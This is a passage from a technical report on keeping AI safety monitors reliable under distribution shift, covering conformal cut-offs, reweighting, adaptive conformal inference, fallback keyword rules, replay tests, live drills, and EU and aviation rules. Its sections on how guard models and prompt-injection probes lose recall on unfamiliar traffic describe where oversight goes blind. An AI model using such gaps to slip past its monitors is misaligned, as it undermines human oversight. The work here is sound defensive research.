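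If the new transcript comes from the same conditions as the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, and eight of those places are at or below the cut-off. This holds however bad the model is, because a worse model produces larger sets. But it doesn't hold after a regime shift.

Coverage is the share of all sets that include the correct label. In the running example, a monitor that called every transcript safe would have 99.9% coverage while missing every unsafe one. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, therefore study a separate cut-off for each class. They prove that old labels and unlimited unlabelled new inputs can't determine these cut-offs after an unrestricted shift, much as Garg and colleagues proved for accuracy. A method without new labels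 can still guarantee coverage, but it must use larger sets than necessary in some situations, which for a guard model means sending more transcripts to reviewers.

Han and colleagues also calculate how many new labels are needed. With K classes, a permitted error rate of a and a permitted chance δ that the guarantee fails, a useful cut-off requires at least

ln(δ/2K) / ln(1 − a)

labels per class. For two classes, a 10% error rate and a 5% chance of failure, that is 42 labels each. In the running example, reviewers would have to read about 42,000 random transcripts to find 42 harmful ones, which would take a team that reads 2,000 a day three weeks.

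### Reweighting old examples

If only the inputs have changed, the company may be able to reuse its old labels. Suppose long transcripts have grown from 10% of traffic to 40%. Each long calibration example then counts four times as much as before and each short one two-thirds as much, so the cut-off reflects the new mix. Gibbs and Candès (2021) explain in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* that this weighting requires the relation between inputs and labels to stay the same. The company must also know, or estimate very accurately, how much more or less common each kind of input has become.

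Leong estimated the weights for four safety classifiers by training a linear classifier to distinguish old embeddings from new ones. An old example that resembles the new ones gets a high weight. For three of the four safety classifiers, however, nearly every calibration example received the lowest permitted weight, 0.1. Equal weights have almost the same effect as no weights, so the adaptation did very little, and the software gave no error. The effective sample size, a common measure of how many examples effectively contribute after weighting, was at its maximum of 300, which would normally be a good sign.

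The weights collapsed because each embedding contained between 768 and 4,096 numbers, but there were only a few hundred examples. With so many numbers per example, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups, even random ones. It then classifies every old example as old with certainty, which pushes that example's weight to the minimum. Leong confirmed this for one of the three classifiers by randomly splitting data that had not shifted. The second classifier was 94% accurate on the examples used to fit it but close to chance on others, and 30% of the weights fell to the minimum.

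Leong then compressed the embeddings to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On known jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. With 64 numbers, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both classifiers' weights did. Leong did not measure whether compression restored coverage on other kinds of shift. For DeBERTa, the one classifier whose weights had not collapsed, reweighting raised coverage by 39 points on paraphrases but only 2 on optimised suffixes.

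A set that contains both labels is always right, so higher coverage doesn't necessarily make a monitor more useful. Leong didn't measure the size of the sets or how many transcripts would have gone to reviewers. The calibration examples were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the labels had changed as well as the inputs. The experiment is good evidence that compression can prevent the collapse, but it doesn't show how much reweighting would help an operator.

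### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès avoid assumptions about the shift by adjusting the cut-off after every labelled case. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, uses one line:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target error rate, and errₜ is 1 if the latest set left out the correct label and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the method adapts. The next cut-off is set so that a share 1 − αₜ₊₁ of the calibration errors are at or below it. The table shows five steps with a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05.

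| Step | αₜ | Share of calibration errors within the cut-off | Correct label in the set? | Next αₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | No | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 94.5% | Yes | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94% | No | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98.5% | Yes | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 98% | Yes | 0.025 |

Each mistake lowers αₜ by 0.045 and each success raises it by 0.005, so it takes nine successes to cancel one mistake. The level can therefore hold steady only if one set in ten is wrong, which is the target. Gibbs and Candès prove that after T labelled cases the observed error rate is within

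(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

of the target, whatever the data do. With the step size in the table, getting within one percentage point is certain after 1,900 labels. With the smaller step of 0.005 that they used in their experiments, it takes 18,100. A larger step adapts faster but makes the cut-off swing more.

The proof works because when the level falls below zero, the set includes every label and can't be wrong, so the level rises again. Even a useless classifier therefore meets the guarantee by returning both labels most of the time. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the ordinary one because it holds only on average over the stream. A month of too many misses followed by a month of excessive caution would satisfy it.

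The method did well on share-price volatility for all 12 companies that Gibbs and Candès examined, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis, when a fixed level failed badly. They judged it by two-year averages, which show little about how it performed in the first few days after a crash. The true volatility was also known almost immediately.

Oversight labels arrive some time after the predictions they evaluate. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that this delay splits the method into separate sequences. If labels take five steps, the level at step 6 depends on the result at step 1 and not on the results at steps 2 to 5, so each of five sequences learns from a fifth of the data. They argue that the effect of a delay depends on how long past errors stay informative. If attackers change tactics every week and labels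 take three weeks, each adjustment responds to an attack that has already ended. The same delay matters much less if the new regime lasts a year. Delay can also make the method overshoot, according to *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026), because several predictions go out before anyone observes the effect of the last correction.

Another difficulty is that reviewers usually label only flagged transcripts. If an operator applies the update to harmful transcripts, aiming to catch 90% of them, the only ones labeled are those the guard model caught. The method therefore records only successes and keeps making the monitor more lenient, even if its real recall is falling. Labels from random review would correct this, but only slowly when harm is rare. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a method for choosing when to request labels,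 which suits oversight better than waiting for them to arrive, but someone still has to provide them.

### Combining detection with adaptation

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses two alarms. The first monitors only the inputs, and when it goes off, the software starts adapting by reweighting the old examples. The second tests whether the errors on new labelled cases match those on the reweighted old ones. If they don't, adapting isn't enough and the model needs retraining.

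They illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more of the patients are young adults, reweighting is enough because the training data includes many young adults. If the patients are much older than any in the training data, there are no similar examples to reweight, and both alarms go off. If a new microbe makes children sicker while the mix of patients' ages stays the same, only the second alarm goes off, which suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

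In tests on health-spending data, a harmless shift set off a standard alarm but not the second alarm in WATCH, and coverage stayed on target. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, WATCH raised the alarm after an average of 116 cases, compared with 537 for a method that tracks coverage failures directly. Under a looser false alarm standard, the advantage shrank, with average delays of 102 and 111 cases. The second alarm should also go off if the weights collapse as they did in Leong's experiment, but only if labels arrive promptly.

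Operators can adapt faster when they know the date of a break. *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (2026) describes two ways to restart at an announced break. One discards the old errors and recalibrates from scratch. The other resets the threshold to a fresh value and temporarily takes larger steps. Operators could use either method after a product launch, provided someone labels new transcripts from the first day.

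### Removing a model's fixed mean

Forecasters have another way to adapt, which is to remove the part of the model that a break is most likely to make wrong. The equilibrium-correction models described earlier predict growth from the gap between the latest level x and a fixed equilibrium m:

growth = g − c(x − m),

where g is normal growth and c is how much of the gap closes each period. Hendry takes the difference between this equation in one period and the next. Both g and m cancel, leaving a forecast of the latest growth minus c times the latest growth. The model keeps what it learned about the speed of adjustment but no longer contains an equilibrium that can become outdated.

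In the earlier example, the equilibrium rises by 0.5 and a tenth of the gap closes each period. If normal growth is zero, growth is 5% in the first period and 4.5% in the second. For the second period, the old model gives a forecast of −0.5%, a rule that repeats the latest growth rate gives 5%, and the differenced model gives 4.5%.

Hendry tested this on British money holdings after a 1984 law allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts. One model used an interest rate that did not reflect this change, and another used the correct rate. The table gives the root mean square error of 20 quarterly forecasts of growth.

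| Forecast | Error |
|---|---|
| Outdated model | 4.9% |
| Outdated model, differenced | 1.8% |
| Correct model | 1.14% |
| Correct model, differenced | 1.79% |
| Same growth as last quarter | 2.25% |
| Average growth over the last four quarters | 1.8% |

Differencing removed almost two-thirds of the outdated model's error but increased the correct model's error by more than half. A forecaster who doesn't know which model is right might accept that trade-off. The differenced model also beat the rule that repeats last quarter's growth, but Hendry gave the models same-quarter values of other variables, which a real forecaster would not have had. The simple four-quarter average did just as well without those values.

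*Smooth robust multi-horizon forecasts* (Martinez, Castle and Hendry, 2022) develops this kind of smoothing and reports that it greatly reduced persistent errors in forecasts of British productivity and US Treasury yields. The earlier break-even calculation shows why smoothing helps. In a stable regime, an average of the last four values has an expected squared error of 1.25s², compared with 2s² for last value. After a shift, the average takes four days to drop the old regime's values, while last value takes one. If the shift is two standard deviations, the average's total error is larger for a time but smaller by the end of the fifth day.

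More elaborate adjustments can do worse. In *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024) fitted a model that predicts British GDP each month from the previous month's figure, using data that included the 2020 lockdowns. The model fitted the lockdown months very badly but forecast the next 18 months well. When they added seven terms to account for the sudden changes, it fitted the past closely but forecast badly. They suggest that the lockdowns changed both the level of GDP and how it moved from month to month, and that the added terms did not capture the second change. Without those terms, a shift pushes the estimated coefficient on last month's figure towards one, so the simple model behaves much like the last-value rule.

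A monitor's fixed threshold is a little like a fixed mean. Instead of using one, an operator could flag the highest-scoring 1.08% of each day's transcripts. If a model update lowers every score equally, this restores the old performance without labels. It does little for the guard model in the running example, which already flags about that share after the shift. That model misses harmful transcripts because it ranks them too low.

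### Weighting systems by recent performance

An operator with several systems can weight each one by its recent results. In a standard method, the operator multiplies a system's weight by a number below one each time that system makes a mistake. Over a long period, the combination's average loss approaches that of the best single system, even if nobody knew in advance which one that was. El Halabi and Brandt mention extensions of adaptive conformal inference that combine several versions of the method in a similar way.

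Suppose the guard model and the simple rule both run continuously, reviewers read every flag, and each harmful transcript a system misses multiplies its weight by 0.9. A fuller version would also penalise false alarms. Before the shift, the rule misses 25 more harmful transcripts a day than the guard model. After it, the guard model misses 20 more a day than the rule. Ten days before the shift therefore give the guard model a lead that takes twelve and a half days after it to cancel. If the operator never lets either weight fall below 5% of the total, the weights are equal again about a day and a half after the shift.

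Reviewers can't count the harmful transcripts that both systems miss, but counting them would lower both weights equally. Most of the speed comes from having the rule already running. If labels came from random review, the same change in weights would require about 140,000 transcripts.

Adding the rule is still better than following whichever system has the higher weight, so the weights are most useful for dividing limited review time between the two systems' flags. The weights can also be noisy, which is probably why they didn't help in the COVID-19 forecasts.

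### Choosing between fallback, adaptation and retraining

| Response | New labels needed | Time to take effect | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a simple rule | None | At once, if reviewers are ready | The rule misses the new harm, or flags too much to read |
| Flag a fixed share of traffic | None | Within a day | The model ranks harmful cases too low, or harm becomes more common |
| Reweight old examples | None | Once there are enough new inputs | The weights collapse, or the meaning of harm has changed |
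| Adaptive conformal inference | A steady supply, including missed cases | The label delay, then many updates | It becomes lenient if labels come only from flags |
| Weight several systems | Labels on cases where they disagree | Days, if all are already running | All the systems miss the same harm |
| Retrain the model | From none to thousands | Hours to months | The new data are mislabelled or omit the next failure |

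Retraining times vary widely because the old labels are sometimes still correct, as they are after a model update. But when harm takes a new form, someone has to find examples of it first, and training on other failures may not help, as Feng and colleagues found with insecure code.

If a retrained probe can be ready within hours, the operator may need a fallback only until then, or not at all. If the inputs have changed but the meaning of harm hasn't, reweighting can start without labels, though the operator should check that the weights aren't nearly identical. When neither applies, it makes sense to add the simple rule first, because everything else has to wait for labels. In the running example, adding it saves 3,670 a day after the shift, or about 77,000 over the three weeks of random review needed to set a new cut-off. The operator can then use reviewers' labels from those weeks to adjust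 the cut-offs and later to retrain the guard model. The retrained model should run in the background before the operator removes the rule.

Adaptation can hide how far the system has moved, so the operator should keep the original cut-off for comparison. The level αₜ can serve as a trigger. If it stays at or below zero, the method can meet its target only by sending every transcript to a reviewer, and the guard model no longer helps choose which ones people read.

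## Testing the fallback before it is needed

Adding a simple rule straight after a shift helps only if the rule works on unfamiliar traffic and people can get it running quickly. Someone has to check both beforehand. The usual test, accuracy on examples held back from the training data, is weak evidence that the rule will work on unfamiliar traffic and no evidence that people can deploy it quickly.

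### Why a random test split misleads

Developers usually train a classifier on a random part of their data and test it on the rest. Both parts come from the same sources, so the test contains no shift. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much this inflates the results of probes that detect malicious prompts, such as jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails that an AI agent reads.

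Fomin tested probes on about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. In ordinary cross-validation, Fomin split the prompts randomly into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, Fomin trained on all the datasets except one and tested on the one left out. For probes on Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, a difference of 8.4 percentage points. On three other models, the difference was between 8 and 17 points.

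Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could also compare accuracy for each dataset separately. The two columns use different samples, so the gaps between them are approximate.

| Dataset | Accuracy, same source in training | Accuracy, whole dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
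| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The gap arises partly because many of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can predict the label by identifying the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. But five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt still had an average gap of 12.5 points, and none of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried improved the result by more than 0.7 points.

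The average also hides large differences between datasets. When tested on a dataset that had been left out, the probe caught 91% of harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% in HarmBench. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

Fomin also tested a less closely fitted probe, which compares a prompt's Mahalanobis distances from the average malicious and average harmless activations. It beat the main probe on 9 of 17 left-out datasets (Fomin had merged two of the 18), but its overall accuracy was 76.0%, compared with the main probe's 81.8%, and it missed far more of the instructions hidden in emails, code and tables. Sim and Park's class averages had a small advantage on hard unseen benchmarks, but Fomin's mixed results mean a team can't assume that the less fitted design will do better on its own traffic.

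A team that plans to fall back to a prompted language model has to test the exact prompt it will use. Fomin asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge inputs using four prompts, and it caught between 11% and 93% of hidden instructions depending on the wording. With the prompt that caught 93%, the model also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. A fifth prompt, which asked the model to reason first, never produced a usable verdict on adversarial inputs.

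*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) used leave-one-dataset-out evaluation to compare possible repairs. Adding a suffix that prompts the model to classify the input raised Llama's AUROC on HarmBench from 0.81 to 0.91 but made little difference for Qwen. Another suffix lowered Llama's AUROC on Mosscap from 0.83 to 0.63. A repair that works for one model or one kind of attack may therefore have no effect on others, or make results worse.

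For an oversight system, the part to leave out could be a product launch, a language or a family of attacks, much as Feng and colleagues kept seven failures out of the training data for MOOD. Closely related data has to be left out too. When Fomin left out both harmful-request datasets together instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. The simple rule needs the same precaution, so someone who hasn't read the left-out attacks should write its keyword list. Even then, the test doesn't measure how well the system resists attackers who adapt to it.

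### Replaying past shifts

A replay test runs the whole arrangement through shifts that have already happened:

1. The team lists past launches, model updates and waves of attacks before looking at how any system coped with them.
2. For each one, it restores the guard model and its thresholds to the versions in use the day before, and checks that the rule contains nothing learned later.
3. It runs the guard model, the simple rule and the combination on the same traffic, with the trigger and the daily limit on reviews in place.
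4. Reviewers label a random sample of transcripts and a sample of those on which the two systems disagree. Old labels mostly cover what the guard model flagged, so using them alone would make it look too good.

A team with few past shifts to test on can construct more from old data. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) did this in *ControlledShifts* for trajectory prediction, the task of forecasting where vehicles and pedestrians will move. They took about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes and held out those that were extreme in one respect. In one version, they held out the 15% most relevant to safety and trained models on the rest. An operator could likewise hold out the longest 15% of transcripts.

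Navarro and colleagues score each model on quality and stability. Quality is a naive baseline's error divided by the model's error. Stability is the model's error on randomly split scenes divided by its error under the constructed shift. A quality score above 1 means the model beat the baseline, and a stability score above 1 means it had less error under the shift than on the random split. Each score combines results on familiar and held-out scenes across five measures of error. The table averages the published scores over three shifts.

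| | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive baseline | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive baseline is the most stable and the least accurate. Even without a shift, its best guess at a final position was off by more than 10 metres, compared with 2.3 for Wayformer, so it had little accuracy to lose. (It isn't an untuned rule, because it is a small neural network with 624,000 parameters that uses only the vehicle's own past movement. Navarro and colleagues thought that a rule assuming constant velocity would be too weak for an informative comparison.)

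An operator should change the scoring in two ways. It is safer to score the period after the shift separately, because the formula takes a geometric mean of the results on familiar and held-out scenes, and a ratio of 2 on one and 0.5 on the other gives 1, the same as no difference. The operator should also score the most important measure separately, because averaging it with others can hide it. Three of the four larger models predicted positions much better than the naive baseline but had worse collision rates.

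In the running example, the daily cost already combines missed harm and review work. The naive baseline is to review nothing, which costs 20,000 a day.

| | Cost before the shift | Cost after the shift | Quality after the shift | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Guard model alone | 5,079 | 14,034 | 1.43 | 0.36 |
| Simple rule alone | 12,052 | 12,052 | 1.66 | 1.00 |
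| Both | 6,384 | 10,364 | 1.93 | 0.62 |

Reviewing nothing ties for first place if the ranking considers only stability. The combination has the highest quality after the shift, even though it loses more than a third of its normal performance.

### How little a few replays prove

Even if the arrangement handles all ten past shifts that the team replays, its failure rate on such shifts could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. At that failure rate, the chance of ten successes in a row is (1 − 0.26)¹⁰, or about 5%.

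| Shifts replayed without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One failure in ten replayed shifts raises the upper limit on the failure rate to 39%. These figures assume that the shifts are independent and that the next one will be of the same general kind. Launching one feature in ten countries provides much less evidence than ten unrelated changes. If the team adjusts the rule after each failed replay until it passes them all, those replays no longer test the rule. The team should therefore hold back a few shifts until the rule is final.

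Recall is also hard to pin down. With 100 harmful transcripts and a recall near 50%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100),

or about 10 percentage points. If the simple rule catches 55 of 100, its true recall could be anywhere from about 45% to 65%. Replacing the guard model after the shift saves money only if the rule's recall is above 45%, so this test barely settles whether replacement is worthwhile. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 385 harmful transcripts.

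Ten harmful transcripts from each of ten shifts are usually more useful than a hundred from one, because more transcripts from the same shift give little information about the next. When six datasets of only malicious prompts were left out of training, Fomin's probe caught between 43% and 99% of the prompts, depending on the dataset. More prompts from any one of those datasets would not have revealed that range.

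### A live drill

A replay can't show whether the engineer on duty has permission to switch to the fallback or how reviewers cope with three times as many flags. To find out, the operator has to force the switch on a working day.

The safest first step is to add the rule alongside the guard model. If the plan is to replace the guard model, that model should keep running in the background during the drill, and a separate reviewer should read the flags that only it raises. To count misses without waiting weeks for labels, the organisers also mix in 100 harmful test transcripts that the reviewers and the rule's designers haven't seen.

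In the running example, adding the rule on a normal day raises the number of flags from 1,079 to 3,984. A team that reads 2,000 a day has 1,984 unread at the end of the first day and about 5,950 at the end of the third. The drill shows whether reviewers read the guard model's flags first or start with the newest.

Each day of the drill costs 1,305, while adding the rule after a real shift saves 3,670 a day. A one-day drill pays for itself if it later gets the rule running about nine hours sooner. If starting the rule for the drill also costs the 5,000 assumed earlier for briefing and disruption, the drill has to get the rule running 1.7 days sooner.

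Forcing the switch to the fallback bypasses the trigger, so the trigger needs its own test. The team can feed the detector a copy of the day's traffic with an artificial shift mixed in, then check whether the alarm reaches someone who can act on it, including on weekends.

To test the return, the organisers first offer the operator a guard model that still has the fault. The operator should reject it, even if the alarm has stopped. The organisers then offer a working model, which should meet the return threshold and minimum stay set in advance. After the return, someone checks that the old settings are back and that the unread flags are still in the queue.

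Before the drill begins, the operator should write down what counts as a failure. The limits below are for the running example. The first is roughly how long the company has, after the CUSUM detector raises the alarm, before it reaches its limit of 300 extra missed transcripts.

| What to record | The drill fails if |
|---|---|
| Time from the order to the rule screening all traffic | It takes more than 16 hours |
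| Unread flags at the end of each day, by system | Any of the guard model's flags are unread |
| Test transcripts that the rule flags | It flags fewer than 45 of the 100 |
| Flagged test transcripts that reviewers read and pass | They pass more than one in ten |
| Transcripts for which a system returned no verdict | Any of them count as safe |
| Decisions about the return | Anyone accepts the faulty guard model |

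The limit of 45 is a compromise. A rule with a true recall of 55% would fail by chance about 2% of the time, but a rule with a true recall of 40% would pass about 18% of the time. Repeating the drill with new test transcripts reduces the risk of passing the weaker rule.

### What the EU and aviation rules require

The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the EU AI Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk AI systems. Whether a system is legally high-risk depends on its purpose and the product it belongs to, so the rules won't cover every monitor. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to make high-risk systems as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. They can achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". The article therefore allows a fallback as one method but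 doesn't require it, and it doesn't mention drills.

These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

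The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amendments article by article and lists none to the wording of Article 15. But the Commission can now limit how the article applies to some products if other EU product laws already give equal protection.

Aviation has much more detailed guidance. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers runtime assurance, mainly for drones. As in Simplex, a safety monitor can switch control from an unverified "complex function" to a recovery function. Several of the standard's requirements would suit an oversight drill. The designer must measure every delay from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery, prevent harmful jolts during the switch, and ensure that the recovery function has an output ready when the monitor selects it. The designer should also define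 an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent frequent switching.

F3269 defines a system's coverage as the conditions in which a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can handle it. Designers may use the system only within those conditions. Separate success rates for the monitor and the simple rule can therefore be misleading. If the monitor detects eight of ten replayed shifts and the rule can handle seven, the system may cover as few as five.

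Neither text recommends untuned rules over fitted ones. Article 15 sets no condition on how simple a backup must be. F3269 requires the recovery function to be "assured", meaning there is enough evidence that its developers met an acceptable level of rigour. A person can fill this role, though in F3269's example of a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the pilot is the unassured function and an autopilot takes over. Under F3269, an untuned rule would therefore need testing to qualify, and a fitted system with enough evidence behind it could qualify too.
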